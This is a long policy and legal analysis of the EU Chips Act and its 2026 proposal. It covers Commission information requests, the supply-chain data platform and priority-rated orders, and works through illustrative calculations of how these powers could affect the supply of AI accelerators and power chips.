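The fine may still be large enough to make companies with little to hide answer. The European Commission estimates that answering a request under its 2026 proposal would take a large company up to ten person-days and cost about €2,783. The maximum fine is over 100 times that cost, so most companies would do better to answer. A chip designer that had promised secrecy to an important customer might prefer to pay the fine.

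### Requests before a crisis

Article 38 of the European Commission's proposal would let the Commission send companies compulsory requests for information without a vote in the Council. The Commission would first need to be aware of a risk of serious disruption to chip supply and consult the Board at an extraordinary meeting. The maximum fines would stay the same.

These requests could also cover more subjects, because Article 38 does not restrict them to production and its disruptions. They only have to be necessary and proportionate for assessing the risk of a serious disruption. Demand can contribute to that risk, as the memory shortage has shown, so the Commission could plausibly ask a designer about unusually large pending orders, perhaps including one for 50,000 accelerators. Article 38 also lacks the national-security exception that applies to requests during a crisis stage.

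The disclosure power would cover companies along the whole value chain that provide services in the EU or offer products on the EU market. An accelerator designer with customers in the EU would have to answer the Commission even if it had no establishment there. Collecting a fine from a company with no European assets would be difficult, but most companies that sell accelerators in large numbers would want to keep access to the European market.

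According to one passage in the proposal's explanatory memorandum, the Commission can send requests only after it has activated the crisis stage. This contradicts Article 38, and also Article 39, under which the Council activates the crisis stage. Only the articles would be binding. The passage may be left over from the 2022 draft, which gave the decision on activation to the Commission.

A Freshfields briefing makes a similar mistake. It first lists information requests among the powers that require a semiconductor crisis, then correctly describes compulsory requests at the alert stage. It also claims that the crisis tools would extend from production facilities to the entire value chain. For information requests, both parts of that claim are wrong. The 2023 Act already covers designers and other supply-chain companies that have no plants, and Article 41 of the proposal, on requests during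 a crisis stage, would still cover only the supply chain.

As a result, a server maker might have to answer questions before a crisis but not during one. The Commission could argue that it may keep using Article 38 after the Council activates the crisis stage, because the article does not rule this out. But the recitals describe these requests as a tool for use before activation.

### The industry data platform

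Article 34 would set up a Business-to-Business Semiconductor Supply Chain Platform, where companies would pool data about their supply chains. The Platform would run stress tests and warn its members about risks. Members would see their own data and anonymised, aggregated reports about everyone else. The European Commission expects to spend about €70 million on setting up and operating the Platform, and wants it to pay for itself in the medium term.

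Companies have a strong incentive to join the Platform, because Article 38 would exempt members from individual requests before a crisis. The Commission would send its questions to the Platform instead. Only "domestic undertakings" can join, but the term includes companies whose owners are based in countries that have signed the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement. The United States has signed it, so a US-owned accelerator designer could join.

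This could leave the Commission with less detail about AI compute than Article 38 seems to provide for. The Platform may have only industry-wide totals, or data too coarse to show a single large order. During a crisis stage, the Commission could still question the designer directly under Article 41, which has no exemption for Platform members. It could not question a server maker this way, because server makers are outside the supply chain, so one that joined the Platform might never have to answer an individual request.

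Article 14(6)(e) would require "European semiconductor technology initiatives", the new name for projects with the Act's special legal status, to join if they are production facilities. The same would apply to "strategic projects", a new category of large cross-border ventures, when they take on the same obligations. A summary table in Freshfields' briefing lists membership as compulsory for all such initiatives and projects, including those that only design chips, but the briefing's main text mentions the limit to production facilities.

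### The five companies under the proposal

The table assumes that none of the companies has joined the Platform.

| Company | 2023 Act, during a crisis stage | Proposed Article 38, after an alert | What it might have to disclose about the example project under Article 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator designer | Must answer if established in the EU | Must answer if it sells in the EU | Size and expected delivery date of the 50,000-chip order |
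| Cloud company with its own AI chips | Must answer about its chips, though an EU subsidiary that only runs data centres could object | Must answer about its chips; less clear for its data centres | Whether its own chips could replace delayed accelerators |
| Server maker | Does not have to answer | Must answer if it sells in the EU | How many accelerators it has received and when it will deliver the servers |
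| Data-centre operator that only buys chips | Does not have to answer | Arguable | Possibly the number of accelerators installed and on order |
| AI developer that only rents chips | Does not have to answer | Almost certainly does not have to answer | Probably nothing |

The server maker's position would change most. It could become the Commission's best source on the example project, because it knows how many accelerators it has received and how many servers still lack parts.

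Data-centre operators are the hardest case. The definition of the value chain extends to a chip's "end use", and running accelerators in a data centre is surely one. Recital 79 of the proposal also lists data centres among the sectors particularly exposed to chip disruptions.

On the other hand, the detailed list in the definition goes from integration in end products to reuse and recycling, without mentioning the operation of those products. If using a chip were enough, every company with a laptop would be on the value chain. The explanatory memorandum also states that the proposal focuses on the semiconductor ecosystem, not on the areas that use chips. The narrower reading seems better, but even that reading would cover an operator that builds its own servers, as some large cloud companies do.

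Under Article 32 of the proposal, the Commission could use the answers not only to manage a shortage but also as evidence for declaring a sector "risk-prone". If the sector then failed to follow the Commission's recommendations, the Commission could require measures such as stockpiling chips or buying from a second supplier. Article 50 would keep the rule that the Commission may use information only for the regulation's purposes.

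### Information given to foreign governments

Under Article 25(7) of the current Act, a company established in the EU must also inform the Commission if a government outside the EU requests information about its chip business. The Commission can then ask the company for similar information. A company that fails to inform the Commission can be fined up to €150,000.

Article 41(7) of the European Commission's proposal goes further and would require the company to give the Commission, without delay, the same information that it gave the foreign government. The duty would apply to companies established under a member state's law and to subsidiaries they own and control. It would cover a US chip designer's EU subsidiary but not the US parent. It is unclear whether the duty would exist only during a crisis stage. The article's title suggests so, but paragraph 7 has no such condition.

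This could matter for AI chips because a foreign government might ask questions that the Commission cannot. If US officials enforcing export controls asked a chip designer's EU subsidiary which customers had bought its accelerators, the Commission would receive the same list. It would receive nothing if they asked the parent company in California instead.

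## How does a priority-rated order work, and who can receive one?

A priority-rated order moves one customer to the front of a chip producer's queue, but the customer still pays for the chips. Even in a crisis, Article 26 of the European Union's Chips Act lets the Commission give these orders to only three groups of chip producers: plants with a special EU status, companies that agreed to accept such orders in return for public money, and companies under a similar order from a foreign government.

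### From the request to the delivery

Suppose the Council has activated the crisis stage, and a maker of hospital heart monitors cannot get a microcontroller, the small chip that runs the device. A plant with the special EU status makes this chip but has already promised its output to other customers for months.

The monitor maker must first qualify for priority. Article 26(4) reserves it for semiconductor users in critical sectors and companies that supply those sectors, if the shortage disrupts or threatens their activities. They must also have taken appropriate precautions that turned out not to be enough. Recital 65 gives purchasing practices and stockpiles as examples, but the Act does not specify how large a stockpile must be. The Commission may ask for evidence of the precautions but does not have to.

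An AI company could also try to qualify, since digital infrastructure is a critical sector. However, a data-centre operator that only buys chips is not a "user of semiconductors" under the Act. Recital 65 refers more broadly to "entities from critical sectors", but it cannot override that definition. The operator would have a stronger case as a supplier, for instance because it runs the record systems of several hospitals. It could then ask for enough chips to keep those systems running. Its claim to chips for training a new frontier model would be much weaker, because the hospitals do not need that model to function.

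The Commission must consult the European Semiconductor Board and then limit priority orders to the critical sectors that the crisis affects. If hospitals and power grids were short of chips but banks had plenty, a supplier of cash machines could not benefit from a priority order.

The plant then has a right to comment on the details of the order and on whether it can carry it out. Article 26(6) forbids the Commission to issue the order in two situations:

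- **The plant cannot fill it.** The plant may lack the right production process or enough capacity, or face some other technical obstacle, even if it puts the order first.
- **The order would do the plant serious harm.** It would have to impose an unreasonable economic burden and also cause particular hardship, such as a substantial risk to the continuity of the business.

Lower profits alone would probably not be enough. Recital 67 adds that the Commission should not order a product that the plant does not supply, so it could not tell a maker of power chips to start producing memory.

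If neither obstacle exists, the Commission can issue the order as a last resort. Its decision must state the legal basis, a deadline and, where applicable, the product, the quantity and the penalties for refusing. The Commission must also consider the plant's legitimate aims and the cost and effort of changing its production sequence.

The price must be "fair and reasonable". Recital 65 suggests using average market prices over recent years, with reasons for any increase, such as inflation or higher energy costs. In a shortage, this could be far less than other buyers would pay. If the microcontroller had cost €10 on average but now sold for €30, an order for 200,000 at the average price would bring in €2 million, which is €4 million less than at the current price. The Act does not compensate the plant for the difference.

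Once the Commission has issued the order, it takes precedence over "any performance obligation under private or public law". A carmaker with a signed contract may have to wait, and so may a government department. The plant is not liable for breaches of contract that the order makes necessary, but it is liable for any others. If the order takes up 2,000 wafers and the plant delivers 3,000 fewer than it promised other customers, it may still owe damages for the remaining 1,000. Recital 70 also leaves the plant's liability for defective products unchanged.

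This exemption protects only the company that receives the order. A carmaker that gets its chips late may owe damages to its own customers, and Article 26 gives it no defence. A court outside the EU might also disregard the exemption if foreign law governs the contract. To limit these risks, Freshfields recommends that producers include force majeure or similar clauses in their contracts, and that their customers secure a right to information if a supplier receives an order.

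### What the Commission can order

The Commission can give priority only to a "crisis-relevant product". Article 2(21) defines this as a semiconductor, intermediate product or material that critical sectors use directly or in their devices. The crisis must also affect the product, and the product must be relevant to a critical sector's crucial functions.

The phrase "required to produce semiconductors or intermediate products" is confusing because it comes straight after "devices used by critical sectors" and so seems to describe those devices. It presumably belongs with the materials and intermediate products. The European Commission's 2026 proposal fixes this with a list. Chips would have to be for critical sectors or their devices, while materials and intermediate products would have to be necessary for making chips. All of them would still have to be affected by the crisis and relevant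 to a critical sector's crucial functions.

An accelerator is clearly a semiconductor, and a particular model of accelerator could meet the definition's other requirements if, for example, hospitals relied on it to analyse scans. The definition applies to the product rather than to each buyer, so the model could qualify even if AI developers bought nearly all the units. The Commission still could not give those developers priority unless they qualified as beneficiaries themselves.

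Servers contain semiconductors but are not semiconductors themselves, and neither is computing time. The Commission therefore could not use a priority-rated order to obtain time on the example developer's 100,000 installed accelerators.

The definition also omits chipmaking equipment, even though a factory that makes such equipment can have the special EU status and the duty to accept orders that comes with it. Its machines would be crisis-relevant only if they counted as "intermediate products", a term the Act does not define. The term usually means part-finished goods, such as processed wafers, that end up in the final product. On that reading, an equipment factory would make nothing that the Commission could order.

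### Plants with the special EU status

The Act has two kinds of recognised facility. An "open EU foundry" makes chips for unrelated companies. An "integrated production facility" may combine manufacturing with other steps, such as design, or may make chipmaking equipment.

Both must be "first-of-a-kind" when they apply, meaning they bring an innovation that is not yet substantively present in the EU and that nobody has committed to build there. The innovation can be better energy efficiency, greater reliability or a new wafer material rather than the most advanced chip process, so a recognised facility may make nothing that an AI developer would want.

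The plant must also benefit the wider European chip industry, keep investing in innovation in the EU and help train skilled workers. It must give an assurance that no foreign public-service obligation could undermine its ability to fill a priority-rated order. If such an obligation arises later, it must tell the Commission.

A company applies for the status voluntarily. The Commission has six months to decide on a complete application and sets the length of the status according to the project's expected lifetime. The company gets faster permits, preferential access to EU-funded pilot lines and a stronger case for national subsidies. In return, it accepts that the Commission may later require it to rearrange its production.

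The Commission can withdraw the status if the application contained incorrect information or the plant no longer meets the requirements. Under Article 15(8), the plant loses its benefits but must still accept priority-rated orders for as long as the status would have lasted. Otherwise, a company could use the status to build its plant quickly and then escape the duty by breaking its other commitments, perhaps just as a crisis made the duty expensive.

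### Companies that accepted the duty for public money

Under Article 26(2), the Commission can also issue priority-rated orders to other semiconductor companies that "accepted such possibility" when they received public support. A national government could, for example, make accepting that possibility a condition of a grant for a new production line, even if the plant never applied for the special status.

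A company that received public money belongs to this group only if it agreed to accept priority-rated orders. Recital 65 also links the group to support for increasing production capacity. A chip company that received a small research grant with no mention of priority orders would not be included.

The size of this group therefore depends on what governments write into their subsidy agreements, so governments could extend the Commission's reach without changing the Act, at least among companies that want subsidies. But a company that could fund its own plant could build it without a grant or the special status, and the Commission could not give it an order under either provision.

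### Companies under a foreign government's order

Under Article 26(3), any semiconductor company established in the EU must inform the Commission if it is subject to a foreign priority order. The Commission can fine a company up to €150,000 if it fails to do so deliberately or through gross negligence. If the foreign order significantly affects certain critical sectors, the Commission may require the company to accept and prioritise European orders as well.

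This could be the widest of the three groups, because a company can belong to it without having applied for anything, taken public money or agreed to the duty. It may not need a chip plant either, because the Act does not define "semiconductor undertaking", and recital 69 refers to companies operating along the supply chain in the EU, which would include designers and suppliers of materials.

Whom Article 26(3) covers also depends on how it applies to corporate groups. Suppose the US government gives a priority order to the Texas plant of a chipmaker whose German subsidiary runs a plant in Germany. If each legal entity counts separately, the German subsidiary is not subject to the US order and the Commission has no power over it. But in EU competition law, an "undertaking" can include a parent and its subsidiaries. If that meaning applied here, a foreign order to one part of a group could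 bring the group's European plants under Article 26.

The Commission can use this power only during a crisis stage, and only after a foreign government has acted. A non-binding request from Washington would probably not be enough, because although Recital 69 mentions a "request", the article refers to a measure to which the company is "subject" and calls it an "obligation".

A company in this position could face demands for priority from both the EU and the US. Under EU law, the Commission's order would override the company's other obligations, but a US authority would not have to accept that as an excuse. If the company could not fill the European order on time, it could raise its lack of capacity at the hearing. The Act does not specify whether capacity already committed to a foreign order counts as available.

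### The penalty for refusing

A company that refuses an order, intentionally or through gross negligence, risks a periodic penalty payment of up to 1.5% of its current daily turnover for each working day. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, the maximum is €1.5 million per working day. At that rate, refusing for three working days would cost the company €4.5 million, more than the €4 million in revenue that the plant in the microcontroller example gave up by filling the order.

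Over a year of about 250 working days, the penalty could reach €375 million, or roughly 1% of annual turnover. A company might accept the penalty if complying with the order would cost it more or drive away its largest customer.

The calculation assumes that "daily turnover" means annual turnover divided by 365. Dividing by the number of working days instead would raise the maximum to about €2.2 million. The Act does not define the term or specify whether the whole group's turnover counts. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is 0.5%, so one with a turnover of €36.5 million would pay at most €500 per working day.

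The Commission must hear the company before imposing a penalty and give it at least 14 days to comment in writing. It must take partial compliance into account and can reduce the final amount once the company has filled the order.

### The missing rules

Article 26(8) requires the Commission to adopt an implementing act setting out the practical arrangements for priority-rated orders. By its own account, the Commission had not adopted one by November 2025, and it appears not to have done so since.

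The Commission would have a reasonable case for issuing an order without the implementing act. Article 26(1) does not make the power depend on that act, and the rest of the article already contains the main conditions. A plant could reply that the missing rules are meant to protect it. Recital 68 says they should include ways to take existing orders into account and to limit the volume of priority orders to what is necessary. Without those rules, the Commission would have to provide the safeguards case by case, and a plant that disagreed could argue that the Commission had acted without the framework the Act requires.

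The practical problems might be more serious. Without the rules, a monitor maker has no set procedure for requesting an order, and the plant's operator does not know how the Commission will calculate the price. There is also no method for choosing between two beneficiaries who need the same production line.

The Commission could draft the rules after a crisis began, but it would need to put them to the committee of member-state officials before adopting them. It could not use the faster route for urgent cases, because Article 26(8) refers only to the ordinary procedure. The process would probably take weeks, even if governments cooperated.

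### Industry's objections

The Federation of German Industries (BDI) criticised the Commission's original draft of the Act in a position paper. Its most basic objection was that a plant can hardly change its production priorities in less than six months. The Act now requires the Commission to hear from the plant's operator first and to drop an order that the plant cannot fill, but this does not make production any faster. A six-month changeover would also increase the risk that the crisis stage ends, and the order lapses with it, before the chips are finished.

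The BDI also pointed out that most chips are customised and certified for a particular use, so a plant cannot simply send them to someone else. This is a good reason not to expect too much from priority orders. They should work best when the beneficiary is already a customer and the plant knows how to make its chip. A new customer would have to order a standard product or wait while the plant adapted its process and tested the result.

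The BDI raised a third concern, whether companies would be compensated for products they could not make and for capital losses. The final Act offers a fair price, an exemption from liability and protection against severe hardship, but no compensation for profits lost on other orders. A plant operator could argue that a fair price should reflect at least some of those losses. Recital 65 weakens that argument because it describes a price based on the average of past prices, although it says only that the Commission "may" use this method.

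The BDI also warned that giving one critical sector priority could quickly worsen the shortage in another. The Act prevents some unnecessary interference by limiting orders to affected sectors, but it does not rank hospitals and power grids if both need the same chips. An order for the hospitals would override the plant's existing contracts with grid suppliers. An implementing act could provide a way to weigh such claims, but none exists.

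Finally, the paper argued that multinational companies need to know when the EU might intervene before they decide to invest there. A company that applies for recognition of its facility knows about the duty when it applies, and a subsidised company knows when it signs its grant agreement. A company that comes under Article 26(3) cannot choose whether to accept the duty, because a foreign government's decision can expose it to European orders years after it built its plant.

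### The US Defense Production Act

The closest foreign equivalent is the US Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Its main powers expire unless Congress renews them. Section 101 provides for priority orders much like those in the Chips Act, but with fewer restrictions. The president can require any company able to fill a contract to accept it and put it ahead of other orders, if the contract is necessary or appropriate for the national defense. These orders don't require a vote on a crisis stage, and the Defense Department routinely gives its contracts a priority rating.

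Section 101 also lets the US government allocate materials, services and facilities, a power the Chips Act lacks. Under the US Commerce Department's rules, an allocation order can require a company to reserve capacity for future priority orders, require it to take or avoid certain actions, or set the maximum quantity available for a particular use. In April 2020, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country during the COVID-19 pandemic.

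The president may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without significant disruption to that market.

During a severe shortage, a US allocation order could in principle cap the number of accelerators available for training frontier models, whereas Article 26 only lets the Commission move a qualifying customer ahead of others. Once a plant has set aside enough capacity for that customer, it can sell the rest of its output to anyone, including a frontier AI project.

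### What the 2026 proposal would change

Article 42 of the European Commission's proposal would keep the procedure, the requirement for an implementing act, the two grounds on which the Commission may not issue an order, the rule on prices and the size of the penalties. It would mainly change who can receive an order.

The proposal would replace the two existing kinds of recognised facility with "European semiconductor technology initiatives" and extend the duty to strategic projects. It would still cover companies that accepted the duty in return for public money, and companies under a foreign government's order. Freshfields leaves out this last group when it lists who could receive an order, and concludes that the duty would always come from a special status or a funding condition. Under Article 42(3), the duty could also come from a foreign government's action.

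An initiative could involve a chip plant, chipmaking equipment, components and materials, electronics manufacturing, or some types of chip design. The 2023 Act already allows equipment factories to obtain the special status. Packaging plants can obtain it too, because the Act treats packaging as part of semiconductor manufacturing. The additions include circuit boards, the substrates used in advanced packaging, a wider range of materials, and stand-alone design work.

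Electronics manufacturing includes the "system integration" of products that contain chips, so even a server factory might obtain the status. But the Commission could order only chips, intermediate products and materials. The proposal would therefore place the duty on some companies whose finished products the Commission could not order.

The drafting also leaves some doubt about which strategic projects could receive orders. Article 42(1) would let the Commission give orders to all of them, but under Article 18(5) they would have the same duties as initiatives only if they met certain requirements. Recital 104 can even be read as covering only those that accepted the duty in return for public support. Several cross-references are also wrong. Under Article 18(9), a project that lost its strategic status would remain subject to Article 43(1), on common purchasing. The Commission presumably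 meant Article 42(1), on priority-rated orders. The limit on penalties contains the same mistake.

Defence companies could get priority under a second law. According to Recital 98, a 2025 regulation on the defence industry has its own priority-rated orders, and the Commission could use both laws to put defence production first.

Including chip design could matter most for AI compute, because accelerator designers decide which customers receive their chips first. The proposal covers "manufacturing-centred" design, which means preparing a design for production, adapting it to the manufacturing process and sending it to a plant for a first prototype. If a company with this status has no plant of its own and sells chips made for it by a foundry in Taiwan, the Commission could argue that the company can still accept a hospital supplier's order and fill it first from the next delivery.

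The designer could reasonably reply that its status would cover a particular design project, not necessarily all the chips it sells. It could add that the proposal defines production capability and capacity in terms of a "facility", which suggests that the Commission had factories in mind. Parliament and the Council can still settle the question in the text, which would be easier now than during a shortage.

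## Could priority-rated orders take accelerators away from an AI project?

At present, the Commission could hardly use a priority-rated order to take leading accelerators away from an AI project, because none of the EU plants it can give orders to makes them. It could delay cheaper parts that AI servers need, such as power chips. The risk to accelerators would grow if the EU built the leading-edge chip plant that the Commission hopes will be in pilot production between 2030 and 2033.

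### Where accelerators come from

Chipmakers name their manufacturing processes in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors on a chip. According to the European Commission, the EU gets almost all of its advanced chips, those below 5 nanometres, from the US and Asia. The Commission's June 2026 impact assessment gives its latest figures for each stage of production.

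| Stage | Main locations or suppliers | The EU's part |
|---|---|---|
| Making advanced processors for other firms (7 nm and below) | Taiwan 77% of foundry capacity, South Korea 23% (2023) | None |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | No significant memory capacity |
| Contract packaging and testing | China and Taiwan 58% of plants, Southeast Asia 13% (2025) | None of the 20 largest companies has its headquarters in the EU |
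| Lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers | ASML (Netherlands) is the only maker of the most advanced type | About 92% of the market |

The foundry figures predate TSMC's Arizona plant, which began making advanced chips in late 2024, so Taiwan's share has probably fallen a little. The packaging figures cover plants of every kind, including many that handle simple chips, so they are weak evidence of who packages accelerators. But the Commission also describes Europe's advanced packaging capabilities as limited. US companies supplied 96% of the AI chips sold in the EU in 2024.

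The EU has one nearly up-to-date plant, Intel's factory in Leixlip, Ireland. It can process about 35,000 wafers a month using a 3-nanometre process, one generation behind the newest. Intel uses this capacity for its own chips, so a company that designs accelerators cannot simply place an order there.

The example developer's 50,000 accelerators on order therefore depend on Taiwan for their processors and on South Korean or US companies for their memory. The EU's strongest contribution is the machines that the Taiwanese foundry uses.

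### The plants the Commission has recognised

By March 2026, the Commission had given five plants a status that obliges them to accept priority-rated orders. It recognised four in October 2025, in an announcement reprinted as Design & Reuse's *Milestone in strengthening Europe's semiconductor manufacturing capacity under Chips Act reached* (2025). The fifth, a packaging plant, is the subject of the European Commission's *Open EU Foundry status granted to innovative chiplet facility* (2026).

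| Plant and owner | Product and process | Planned output | Possible use in an AI server |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMC, Germany (TSMC, Bosch, Infineon and NXP) | Processors and other logic chips for outside customers, at 28/22 nm and later 16/12 nm | 480,000 wafers a year by 2029 | Simple controllers, but not leading accelerators |
| ams-OSRAM, Austria | Chips that combine analogue and digital circuits, at 180 nm | Not announced | Sensors and monitoring |
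| Infineon, Dresden, Germany | Power chips and analogue chips | Not announced | Power supply |
| STMicroelectronics, Italy | Silicon carbide power chips on 200 mm wafers | Up to 15,000 wafers a week at full capacity in 2033 | Power supply |
| Silicon Box, Novara, Italy | Packaging and testing of chiplets, small chips that work together as one | About 10,000 panels (large sheets of chips packaged together) a week at full capacity in 2033 | Packaging of processors |

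STMicroelectronics gave its planned output when it presented the plant in May 2024, and the Commission gave the figure for Silicon Box when it approved a subsidy in December 2024. The last column describes what each type of product can do, not whether the plant has AI customers. Silicon Box comes closest to supplying AI projects, since the Commission expects its packaging technology to serve AI and data centres, but the plant would still need processors and memory from elsewhere.

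Infineon and STMicroelectronics matter because they make power chips. An AI server receives electricity at a far higher voltage than its processors can use, and power chips lower the voltage in several steps. A server missing one of these chips may be impossible to finish.

The Commission may also be able to give orders to companies that promised to accept them in return for subsidies. According to the European Commission's *Commission approves €659 million German State aid for four new semiconductor facilities*, four more companies have agreed to fill orders on a priority basis during a shortage, and are applying for recognition:

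- Element 3-5 will make silicon carbide wafers with a high-quality top layer.
- Vishay will make power chips, mainly for cars.
- KLA will make equipment that measures wafers during production.
- KETEK will make specialised chips for detectors.

eeNews Europe's *EU backs German chip fabs with €623m state aid* reports that GlobalFoundries in Dresden and X-FAB in Erfurt have made similar promises. GlobalFoundries is by far the larger producer. It plans to raise its capacity from about 950,000 to 1.1 million wafers a year by the end of 2028, according to heise online's *Globalfoundries receives 495 million euros for foundry expansion*. Its most important process is 22-nanometre, which is too old for leading accelerators.

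The US chipmaker onsemi applied for recognition of its Czech plant in January 2025 and agreed to prioritise orders in a shortage, according to Verdict. The plant will make silicon carbide power chips and should open by 2027, according to EU Reporter's *Commission approves €450 million Czech State aid*. QuantumDiamonds, which plans a German factory for chip-testing equipment, is also applying for recognition, according to the European Commission's *Commission approves €76 million German State aid*.

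These promises give the Commission more influence over power chips and simple processors, but none over the supply of leading accelerators.

### Taking accelerators directly

The Commission could not use ESMC to impose priority-rated orders on the Taiwanese plants of TSMC, which part-owns ESMC. The duty to accept these orders falls on the recognised plant in Dresden, and the Commission cannot order a product that this plant is unable to make.

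Intel's Leixlip factory has the right kind of technology but is not among the five recognised plants. The Commission could give it a priority-rated order only if Intel had agreed to accept such orders in return for public money, or if a foreign government's priority order brought the company under Article 26(3). Even then, the order would displace Intel's own chips. If these included ordinary server processors, which AI servers need alongside their accelerators, some AI servers could be delayed.

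Article 26(3) might let the Commission divert the accelerators themselves, though this is unlikely. Suppose the US government gives a priority order to the company that designed the example developer's chips. The company has a subsidiary in the EU, and the US order leaves European hospitals short of accelerators for analysing scans. If the Commission could treat the parent and subsidiary as one "semiconductor undertaking", it might require the company to fill a hospital supplier's order before the developer's.

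The supplier would qualify as a beneficiary if it had taken reasonable precautions. If the supplier needed 2,000 accelerators, the developer would temporarily lose 4% of its order. The developer could notice the shortfall within weeks if the designer had finished chips ready to ship, or months later if the foundry still had to make them.

This argument relies on a broad reading of "undertaking" and on a US order that the EU does not control. The designer could also reply that it had no chips left after serving the US government. The Commission would be unwise to plan for a crisis on this basis.

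### A leading-edge plant in the 2030s

A leading-edge plant in the EU would make such an order much simpler. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) describe a factory that would make advanced chips and combine them in advanced packages, at a cost of €20 to €40 billion in public and private money. The Commission wants the factory to make AI chips, among others, but has not announced how many wafers it would process.

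Suppose that the plant processes 2,000 wafers a month during pilot production and that the example developer has ordered its 50,000 accelerators there. Each accelerator contains two processor dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. Each die measures 800 square millimetres, and 60% of the dies work.

A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across. A common approximation for the number of dies on it divides the wafer's area by the die's area, then subtracts an allowance for incomplete dies at the edge:

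π × 300² ÷ (4 × 800) − π × 300 ÷ √(2 × 800) ≈ 88 − 24 = 64

At a 60% yield, about 38 of 64 dies work, which is enough for 19 accelerators. The developer's whole order would need about 2,600 wafers.

Suppose a maker of telephone network equipment needs 300,000 smaller chips, each measuring 100 square millimetres. About 640 fit on a wafer, and a larger share of them work because each defect ruins less silicon. With the same density of defects, the plant gets roughly 600 good chips from each wafer and needs 500 wafers to fill the order.

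If all 500 wafers came out of the developer's allocation, the developer would lose about 9,600 accelerators, or 19% of its order. A modest priority-rated order can therefore displace a lot of AI compute, because accelerators use so much silicon.

Usually, though, the order would only delay the accelerators. At 2,000 wafers a month, the pilot plant would need about a week to process the extra 500 and could then return to its original queue, so the developer would get all its accelerators about a week late. At a full-scale plant processing 20,000 wafers a month, the order would use less than a day's output. To displace all 50,000 accelerators, the Commission would have to give priority to about 1.6 million of the network chips, which would take the pilot plant about five and a half weeks.

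Yields are often lower with a new process. If only 30% of the large dies worked, 500 wafers would provide enough working dies for just 4,800 accelerators. But the developer's order would then need twice as many wafers and spend twice as long in the queue, giving priority orders more time to interrupt it.

The priority-rated order would mainly affect wafers that the plant had not started. Each chip design needs its own patterns, so the plant cannot turn half-finished accelerators into network chips. If new wafers took four months to make, and the chips another two to package and install in servers, the developer would notice the delay after about six months.

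Losing 19% of its processors might not affect the developer at all if high-bandwidth memory were even scarcer. If the developer could get memory for only 60% of its accelerators, the loss would not reduce the number it could finish, because it would still have processors for 81% of them.

The Commission could give priority-rated orders to such a plant if it had the status of a European semiconductor technology initiative, or met the requirements for strategic projects. Finding a beneficiary could be harder, because the network company would need a chip design that already worked with the plant's process. Adapting one could take longer than the crisis. Defence and telecommunications companies are more likely to have such a design than makers of hospital monitors, whose products mostly use older chips.

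### Taking a power chip instead

If a priority-rated order delays an AI project before the 2030s, it will most likely be an order for power chips. Infineon's Dresden plant has the status needed to receive such orders, and many companies that supply critical sectors use power chips. A maker of electricity grid equipment, for example, could qualify for an order if it had kept reasonable stocks and still run out.

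The order would start to affect the project when its server maker ran out of chips. If the server maker held two months' supply, servers could be late about two months after the plant began sending finished chips to the grid supplier instead. If the plant changed only which wafers it started, and these took three months to make, the delay would start after about five months. On these illustrative figures, an order could have an effect within a 12-month crisis stage.

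The AI project would nevertheless need little silicon. Suppose each accelerator needs 60 power chips of three square millimetres each. The 50,000 accelerators on order would then need 3 million chips. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 20,000, so the project would need only around 150 wafers. At that volume, a large plant could probably fill the grid supplier's order and still serve the AI project.

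Article 26 requires the plant to put the beneficiary first, but does not specify which other customer has to wait. A plant that expects to sell more to AI companies in future would have a reason to delay a washing machine maker instead of an AI project. The Commission has no power under Article 26 to make it delay the AI project.

The server maker could also buy similar power chips from manufacturers in the US or Asia. Testing a replacement might take weeks or months, and longer if the replacement required a new circuit board. A priority-rated order would hurt the project most if the part was unusual, the server maker had little stock, and the plant could not delay a less valuable customer instead.

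### Taking lithography machines or materials

The EU's dominance in lithography seems to give it a more powerful way to affect AI compute. ASML makes the machines that foundries need to produce leading accelerators, and the German company Carl Zeiss supplies the mirrors and other optics for those machines. If the Commission could redirect the machines to European chip plants, a foundry in Taiwan would get fewer of them.

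The Chips Act almost certainly does not allow this. Neither company's factories are among the five recognised plants. Even if the Commission could give the companies orders, chipmaking equipment would be crisis-relevant only if it counted as an intermediate product. Carl Zeiss's optics could be called intermediate products because they become part of a larger machine, but this argument is weak because they never become part of a chip.

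The same problem arises with KLA, which has agreed to fill orders on a priority basis. The European Commission says KLA's new German factory will make tools for leading-edge and near-leading-edge manufacturing, but the Commission probably could not order any of them.

A European chip plant that supplied hospitals and needed another machine might benefit from a priority-rated order, but it would struggle to show that the machine was necessary to end the crisis. If installation and testing took six months and the first chips took another four, hospitals would wait ten months for any benefit.

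The missed delivery would also take about a year to affect the AI project, including two months for packaging and server assembly. Even then, the foundry in Taiwan could still make the 50,000 accelerators on order with the machines it already had. The project would be more likely to have trouble with a later order, because the foundry would not have expanded as planned.

Materials fit into the Act more easily because its definition of a crisis-relevant product includes them. According to the European Commission, Merck of Germany and Air Liquide of France together have over half of the world market in advanced precursors, the chemicals used to build up layers on a chip. A European chip plant that supplied a critical sector and could not get precursors might qualify for priority.

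The Commission would still need authority over the company that makes them. Merck and Air Liquide also have no recognised plants, although either could agree to accept priority-rated orders in return for a subsidy. The 2026 proposal would make such authority more likely by letting makers of specialised materials obtain recognised status.

A foundry in Taiwan would first use its stocks and then look for another supplier. If its stocks lasted two months, and chips took another six to make, package and install, the disruption would reach the AI project after about eight months. The effect would probably be small because EU plants make less than 10% of the world's chips, mostly simpler ones, and so need only a modest share of these chemicals. Merck and Air Liquide also have factories outside the EU that could supply Asian customers.

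### Can an AI data centre go to the front of the queue?

Priority orders could also help an AI project. Annex IV of the EU Chips Act lists digital infrastructure as a critical sector but does not define it. Recital 63 refers to the annex of a 2022 directive on critical services, which lists providers of cloud computing and data-centre services under digital infrastructure. A company that rents out computing power therefore has a good argument that it belongs to a critical sector.

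An operator that only buys finished servers does not qualify as a beneficiary, because it is not a "user of semiconductors" under the Act. A cloud company that builds its own servers has a better claim, because the definition covers companies that make products containing chips, even if they do not sell those products.

The server maker has the strongest claim, because it produces goods that contain chips and also supplies a critical sector. Suppose it has accelerators for the example developer's data centre but cannot get power chips. If the data centre also provides cloud services to banks and hospitals, the server maker could ask the Commission to put its order ahead of a carmaker's at Infineon's plant.

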